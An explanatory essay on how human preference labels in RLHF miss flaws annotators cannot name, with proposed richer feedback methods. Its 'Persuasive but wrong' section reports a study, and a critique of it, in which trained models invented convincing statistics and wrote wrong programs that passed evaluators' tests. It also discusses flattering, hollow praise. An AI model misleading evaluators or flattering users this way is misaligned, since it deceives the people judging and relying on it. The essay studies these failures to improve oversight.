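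More recent results also show overconfidence in models' probabilities, if not in their wording. Yao and colleagues found that the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Later training had greatly increased their confidence but usually improved their accuracy by only a few points.

An annotator who notices false confidence could in principle call the response "overconfident", but she often does not know the right answer. She may therefore feel that a response sounds too sure and still have no grounds for choosing the alternative. A study could detect this by asking annotators how much they trust each response as well as which one they prefer.

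### Familiar text and lost variety

Assistants often give similar answers even when a request, such as one for a joke, has many good answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this partly to typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text to novel text. Even a slight bias would have a large effect. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to write one joke as another equally good one, and annotators choose the more likely joke 53.5 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that joke over the other by about 4, from 4:1 to 16:1. If the score rises steadily with familiarity at this rate, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A joke that began at 40 percent, against six others at 10 percent each, would end at 73 percent.

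If typicality bias causes the loss of variety, annotators like typical answers, at least in the moment. But a loss of variety doesn't prove that they do, because training can also reduce variety by amplifying a slight preference for something else. If an assistant writes ten jokes equally often, and 55 percent of people prefer one of them to each of the others, that joke's share grows from 10 to 45 percent, even if it is the most original of the ten.

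Staleness may not show in any single response. Each joke an assistant tells can be good, and each label correct, while the assistant becomes tedious to anyone who asks for a joke more than once. Annotators who compare two responses to one request cannot record this complaint in their labels, even if they can state it perfectly.

Much of the variety may survive training. A technique called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no further training, prompts a model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers worked about as well or better. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers when asked for a list and 77.6 percent with the technique's original prompt. For a Llama model, the figures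 were 92.4 and 89.3 percent. Training may therefore change which answer comes first more than it removes the others, though questions with a list of right answers are an easier test than jokes.

### Persuasive but wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training can make wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The evaluators judged responses from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

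For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but people approved more of the responses.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
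|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they were making an effort. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and one evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators also became fully confident in more of the wrong answers about stories. This is strong evidence that they didn't notice the errors in that task, and it counts against the idea that they had doubts they didn't express.

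It is much less certain whether ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original study's code cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the stories. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, which gave it a strong incentive to sound correct instead. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

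They then repeated the story task with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they removed the stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two cases. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many companies also have to shorten inputs, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

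The critics are right that assistants aren't normally trained this way, and the size of the effect on stories is probably a poor guide to practice. But annotators do face the situation the reply describes. An annotator judging comments on a business plan can't know whether the founder will succeed, just as the reward model had no access to the story. Training seems more likely to favour truth over persuasion when whoever gives the reward can check what is true.

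The programming result has held up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

That task also comes closest to showing what happens to a doubt that someone can't explain. The student evaluators gave a confidence rating rather than a yes or no, and after training they accepted more wrong programs at 75 percent confidence but not at 100 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students hesitated because they knew the problems were hard. If so, they should have been equally hesitant about correct programs. If they were more hesitant about wrong ones, their ratings held some information about which programs were wrong, and the researchers lost it by counting every rating above 50 percent as approval.

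## Can richer feedback say what a comparison cannot?

A confidence rating is one of several things annotators could enter besides a choice. The table shows what Ruth might record about response A (the flattering comments on the business plan) and how engineers could use her entries.

| Format | A possible entry from Ruth | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Something is wrong" with A, or "both bad" | Lowers the flagged response's own score |
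| Marked passage | Highlights two sentences of praise | Discourages those words instead of the whole response |
| Critique | "Reads like a brochure" | Teaches a model to criticise drafts |
| Edit | Deletes the two sentences | Makes a new pair, with the edited version preferred |
| Label with a reason | Chooses A "because of its tone" | Gives tone more of the credit for the choice |
| Rubric | Scores A against written criteria | Turns the total into the reward |

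### Flags

A flag takes one click, and an annotator needs no words to use it. Training needs a small change to make use of it, because the Bradley-Terry penalty only compares two scores. A verdict on a single response requires a fixed threshold t:

P(response is acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − t)))

Suppose t is 2 and response A scores 3.0, which gives it a 73 percent chance of being acceptable. If A and B both fail to ask about the founder's savings, and this lowers each score by 2 points, A's chance falls to 27 percent. The gap between A and B stays the same, so a comparison of the two would not reflect the drop.

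The lower scores change the assistant's behaviour only if it sometimes writes a response without the flaw. If every response to a request loses 2 points, training produces the same assistant as it would without the deduction. A "both bad" button is therefore mostly useful for showing designers which requests to look at.

Richer ratings also lose information if engineers turn them back into rankings. *What Is Missing* (2026) presents a rating system whose scores people can interpret directly, and reports higher win rates on the task used for training. The system works with existing training methods because it turns its scores into a ranking, but the ranking again leaves out flaws that all the responses share.

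### Marked passages, critiques and edits

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had annotators mark faulty stretches of text, some shorter than a sentence, and label the type of error. If the hollow praise takes up 30 of response A's 120 words, marking it shows which quarter of the response to discourage. But annotators chose the type of error from a list, so they could label hollow praise only if the list included it. Ruth would be better served by marking text without having to choose a category.

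HelpSteer3, the collection that includes HelpSteer3-Preference, also contains written critiques of responses and edited versions of them. These were used to train one model that criticises a draft and another that revises it. Unlike a preference label, a critique can mention something that both responses lack. But the annotator still has to put the problem into words, and a model given a vague critique such as "reads like a brochure" could just cut the bullet points.

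Edits seem more promising for flaws that annotators can't name. Ruth can delete the two sentences of praise without being able to say what is wrong with them. The two versions then differ in almost nothing else, so a reward model can't easily attribute the improvement to layout, although it could still learn that shorter responses are better. An edit can also supply a better response that the assistant never writes, for example by adding a question about savings. However, editing takes more work, and an annotator who is good at spotting a weak response may not be good at repairing it.

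### Reasons attached to labels

Asking annotators which features mattered can make each label more informative. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* illustrates this with someone foraging for mushrooms. If she says she prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, she may be implying that its weight, which she didn't mention, doesn't matter to her.

That inference is sensible for mushrooms, but it would be wrong in Ruth's case. If she explains that she chose A for its tone, a model that makes this inference will treat her silence about everything else in A, including the hollow praise, as evidence that she didn't mind it.

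In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the reasons a model attributed to them. A language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition. In one experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas. In another, 449 people chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences and confirmed or removed each one. Others could adjust how strong each preference was, and a third group only made choices.

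The table shows how much better the resulting models predicted people's other choices, in percentage points.

| What changed | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Also letting people adjust the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from restricting the model to differences that a person might plausibly care about, which required no extra feedback from participants. The corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices.

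Participants preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even for films in the confirm-or-remove group, where the corrections didn't improve prediction. A company shouldn't take users' approval of such a profile as proof that it is accurate.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also built 15 dimensions for AI responses, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but didn't test them on people. These dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with 15 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines. Participants in the experiments could edit only the model's dimensions. Ruth could report that she cares less about emotional resonance than the model estimated, but she couldn't add a dimension for praise that would fit any plan.

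### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can replace the preference label altogether. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used scores on written criteria as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose the rubric for the business plan gives 5 points for identifying the biggest gap, 3 for encouragement and 2 for clear organisation:

reward = points earned / points available

Response A is encouraging and clear, so it earns 0.5. Response B is clear and mentions the missing budget, so it earns 0.7. These scores correct the annotators' majority preference for A, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the rubric's weights. But adding one sentence about the budget to A would raise its score to 1.0, so an assistant trained on this reward would learn to write responses like that.

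Rubrics suit flaws that experts can already describe. Once written, they also cost little per response because an AI judge does the scoring. Their weakness is that selecting by stated criteria can lose preferences nobody has stated, an effect that Spangher and colleagues measured.

### Asking annotators to reflect

Annotators might find better words with more time and some help. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this with 30 crowdworkers, using a method they call reflexive annotating. Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short adverts, one for a secretary and one for a beauty product. They highlighted the passages that mattered, tagged each with a part of their identity, and explained the connection. The researchers interviewed five of the participants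 afterwards.

The reflections contained details that a rating and a demographic form would not have recorded. One Black woman criticised the job advert from her perspective as a woman, but objected to the beauty advert because it implied that darker skin was inferior. Another participant first rated the job advert "very fair", but when she was asked to reread it, she noticed that the demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual applicants.

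Other entries were less useful. One participant highlighted "exclusive" in the beauty advert and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", so readers can't tell whether she approved. Another criticised the exclusion of people on low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender.

The task took 32 minutes on average and 67 at most. At £9 an hour, the average comes to about £4.80 per person for two texts. Some participants also found the task upsetting. One recalled painful childhood memories of trying to fit in, another felt guilty about the advantages of being white, and a third worried about who would see her data. Some participants wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice to withdraw, but it could also reflect confusion or haste.

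The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this detail a plain request for reasons would have produced. Participants rated single texts that the researchers had loaded with cues about fairness, not pairs of AI responses. Nobody trained a model on the results, so it is still untested whether such reflections would help in training. The researchers sensibly suggest keeping the method for high-stakes or morally complex questions. The method would probably have helped the disabled annotator who objected to "inspiring", since her objection drew on her own experience. Ruth's objection drew on having read other business plans. The list of identity tags didn't cover that, although participants could add their own.

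### Finding names in existing labels

Instead of asking annotators for words, researchers can look for patterns in the choices they have already made and name the patterns afterwards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that earlier work used to find readable features inside reward models. They apply it to the differences between two responses. For the business plan, it would work like this:

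1. An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. The researchers subtract B's numbers from A's.
2. The autoencoder, trained on such differences from the whole dataset, describes this one using 32 features. On average only four are active in any pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
3. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which it is strong and writes a short description of what separates the responses. It repeats this with other examples to produce five candidate descriptions.
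4. A smaller GPT-5 model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better. The researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's values, and drop the feature if the match could be due to chance. About 20 of the 32 features survive.
5. A statistical model estimates how much each surviving feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

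In Community Alignment, one of the seven datasets they studied, this produced the description "frames things optimistically, omitting critique". Responses with that feature won 12 percentage points more often. The feature is close to what is wrong with response A, and no annotator had to describe it.

The features predicted choices fairly well, averaging 0.672 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. The share was 93 percent on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF.

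Some of the Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing. A judge model found that 60 percent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features. With four randomly chosen inactive features, it found matches for 33 percent, so the judge accepted loose matches, but the difference is large.

Designers can also act on a named feature. LMArena users strongly disliked refusals, which lost 31 percentage points, and the pairs where this feature was strongest often contained a proper refusal and a harmful answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest pairs. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2 percent of safety questions right, up from 8.9 percent; guessing would give 25 percent. Its other scores barely changed. The researchers overruled the users, which is reasonable if labels are meant to extend the designers'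 judgement but harder to justify if they are meant to represent the public.

Names can mislead, too. Community Alignment's annotators marked responses down by 34 points when they mentioned environmental sustainability, probably because the mentions were irrelevant, not because the annotators didn't care about the environment. In the examples, sustainability came up where nobody had asked about it, such as in advice on building a first website. A reward model could wrongly learn to penalize the topic itself.

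The method would struggle with hollow praise for a similar reason. It uses only the responses, but whether praise is hollow depends on the plan. Adding information about how the response fits the request improved prediction on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, so it may be worth including. The method also has only 32 features, so a rare flaw is unlikely to get its own.

The method is more useful for flaws that both responses share, because its first four steps need no labels. Designers can list how their pairs differ before paying anyone to judge them. If none of those differences involves asking about savings, training on the labels probably can't teach the assistant to ask.

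*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses a language model to read individual preference pairs and propose principles that would explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles and ranks them by how well they fit the labels, which produces a short "constitution" for the dataset. Designers can use this constitution to look for annotators' biases or to label new pairs.

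Movva and colleagues compared the top ten results from each method on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were usually broader, such as answering the question with specifics, and missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. However, Movva and colleagues invented the feature method, and the principles did at least as well on one of the five datasets. Using both methods seems wise, since each found things the other missed.

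All these methods describe features in existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for concepts that models use but people have no term for. Engineers add a word to a model's vocabulary and train its meaning without changing the rest of the model. In the paper's demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied. People already have words for both, so these results don't show that the method can capture a concept nobody has described. But a company could try training a word on responses that annotators had flagged, asking the model for text with more or less of whatever the word captured, and seeing whether the annotators recognise what bothered them.

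### Can AI judges supply the missing judgement?

A good enough AI judge might notice hollow praise by itself. It would need to match experts on questions that have no answer key, where experts rely on experience. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs, and rated their own confidence. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time.

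Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60 percent of pairs, and Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish any other model's performance from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent on pairs at its lowest effort setting. When it rated proposals one at a time, its score rose from 46 percent at low effort to 58 percent at the highest. It was the only one of the five models in this experiment that improved with more reasoning in both formats.

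Two of the models' errors matter for preference labels. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs. A judge that makes this second error might well favour response A, which follows the guidelines literally.

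The test may understate what both the experts and the model can do. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. The test had 92 pairs, many of which share a proposal, so differences of a few points mean little. Judging research proposals is also harder than spotting a founder's missing budget, which most current models would probably do. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a judge good at mathematics also has an expert's sense of quality.

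The study also shows how to get more consistent judgements from human experts. Researchers agreed on 53 percent of comparisons before discussing the proposals together, and on 68 percent of those they judged with strong confidence after discussion. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49 percent afterwards. Judging by the transcripts, 17 percent of disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, 23 percent from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21 percent from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

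Keeping only confident judgements suits a test that needs reliable answers, but it is a poor way to look for flaws that annotators can't name, because they will rarely report strong confidence in those cases.

### From a flag to a name

A company could combine these methods to turn Ruth's unease into something other annotators can use. None of the studies above tested the whole sequence, and the numbers here are invented.

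The company starts with 1,000 pairs of comments on users' work, or 2,000 responses, of which 200 contain hollow praise. Ten annotators judge each pair. After choosing, they can flag either response as "off" without giving a reason, and flags don't affect their pay. As in the earlier example, 30 percent of annotators can sense hollow praise. Suppose they flag 60 percent of the responses that contain it and, for various reasons, 5 percent of those that don't, while the other annotators flag 5 percent of all responses.

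With one annotator per pair, about two thirds of the flags would be on responses without the flaw, so the company follows up only on responses flagged by at least three of ten annotators. The table shows what it would find, depending on how many annotators can sense the flaw.

| Annotators who sense the flaw | Hollow responses found, of 200 | Other responses found, of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74 | 21 |
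| 10% | 16 | 21 |
| 2% | 4 | 21 |

Next, the annotators who flagged these responses highlight whatever bothered them and describe it in a few words, working separately. They do this after choosing because explaining first can distort a preference. One writes "reads like a brochure", another "did it open the file?" and a third "you could say this to anyone". Most of the highlights fall on the opening praise, and that alone is informative. The company could also run Movva and colleagues' method on these pairs to look for features that predict flags instead of choices.

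To compare the descriptions, the company gives each new annotator one of them and asks which of two unfamiliar responses has the same fault. If annotators choose correctly 58 percent of the time with "reads like a brochure" and 80 percent with "you could say this to anyone", the second is the better basis for a name. The company names the fault "interchangeable praise" and defines it as praise that would still fit if the user had sent a different plan. It adds two examples and one near miss, a warm response whose praise depends on details of the plan.

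The company then relabels a sample of new pairs. Half the annotators, chosen at random, receive the name and its definition. The rest receive a definition of some unrelated fault, such as inconsistent spelling, in case any warning makes people read more carefully. Suppose the name enables 60 percent of those who used to miss the flaw to see it. The share who notice it rises from 30 to 72 percent, and the flattering response's share of the labels falls:

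0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.30

If the comparison group's share falls only from 59 to 55 percent, most of the change is due to the name. A much weaker effect would still reverse the majority, because fewer than one in five of the people who missed the flaw would have to learn to notice it.

Two checks remain before the name goes into the guidelines. First, annotators who know the definition should agree on which responses it fits, as measured by kappa. Second, because people can also agree on a bad rule, the name should predict something that wasn't used to define it. It could predict flags from annotators who have never heard of it, on responses that nobody consulted when writing the definition. Better still, it could predict which founders later say the advice failed to warn them. If it predicts neither, the annotators' agreement probably reflects a habit the company taught them.

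The process can fail at the start. If only 2 percent of annotators sense the flaw, the company finds four hollow responses among 25 and will struggle to see what the four have in common. Recruiting people who have read many business plans would help more than adding votes, but the company has to guess which experience matters. If all 2,000 responses contain hollow praise, annotators may stop noticing it, and the company will have no better examples for comparison unless someone edits a few responses. Ten judgements on each of 1,000 pairs would cost at least $10,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label, before any follow-up work.

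Flags can reflect prejudice as well as insight. If annotators flag a dialect, the same steps could produce a clearly named pattern that annotators largely agree on and that predicts other people's flags well. Before the company adopts a rule, someone who speaks the dialect should see the highlighted passages and have the right to object.

The name may also not cover everything that bothered the annotators. An assistant trained to avoid interchangeable praise could learn to write "Your focus on sourdough is inspiring", which fits only a bakery's plan but still doesn't help the baker. Annotators would still need the flag button after the guidelines change, and the company would need to watch for responses that follow the new rule but still bother people.
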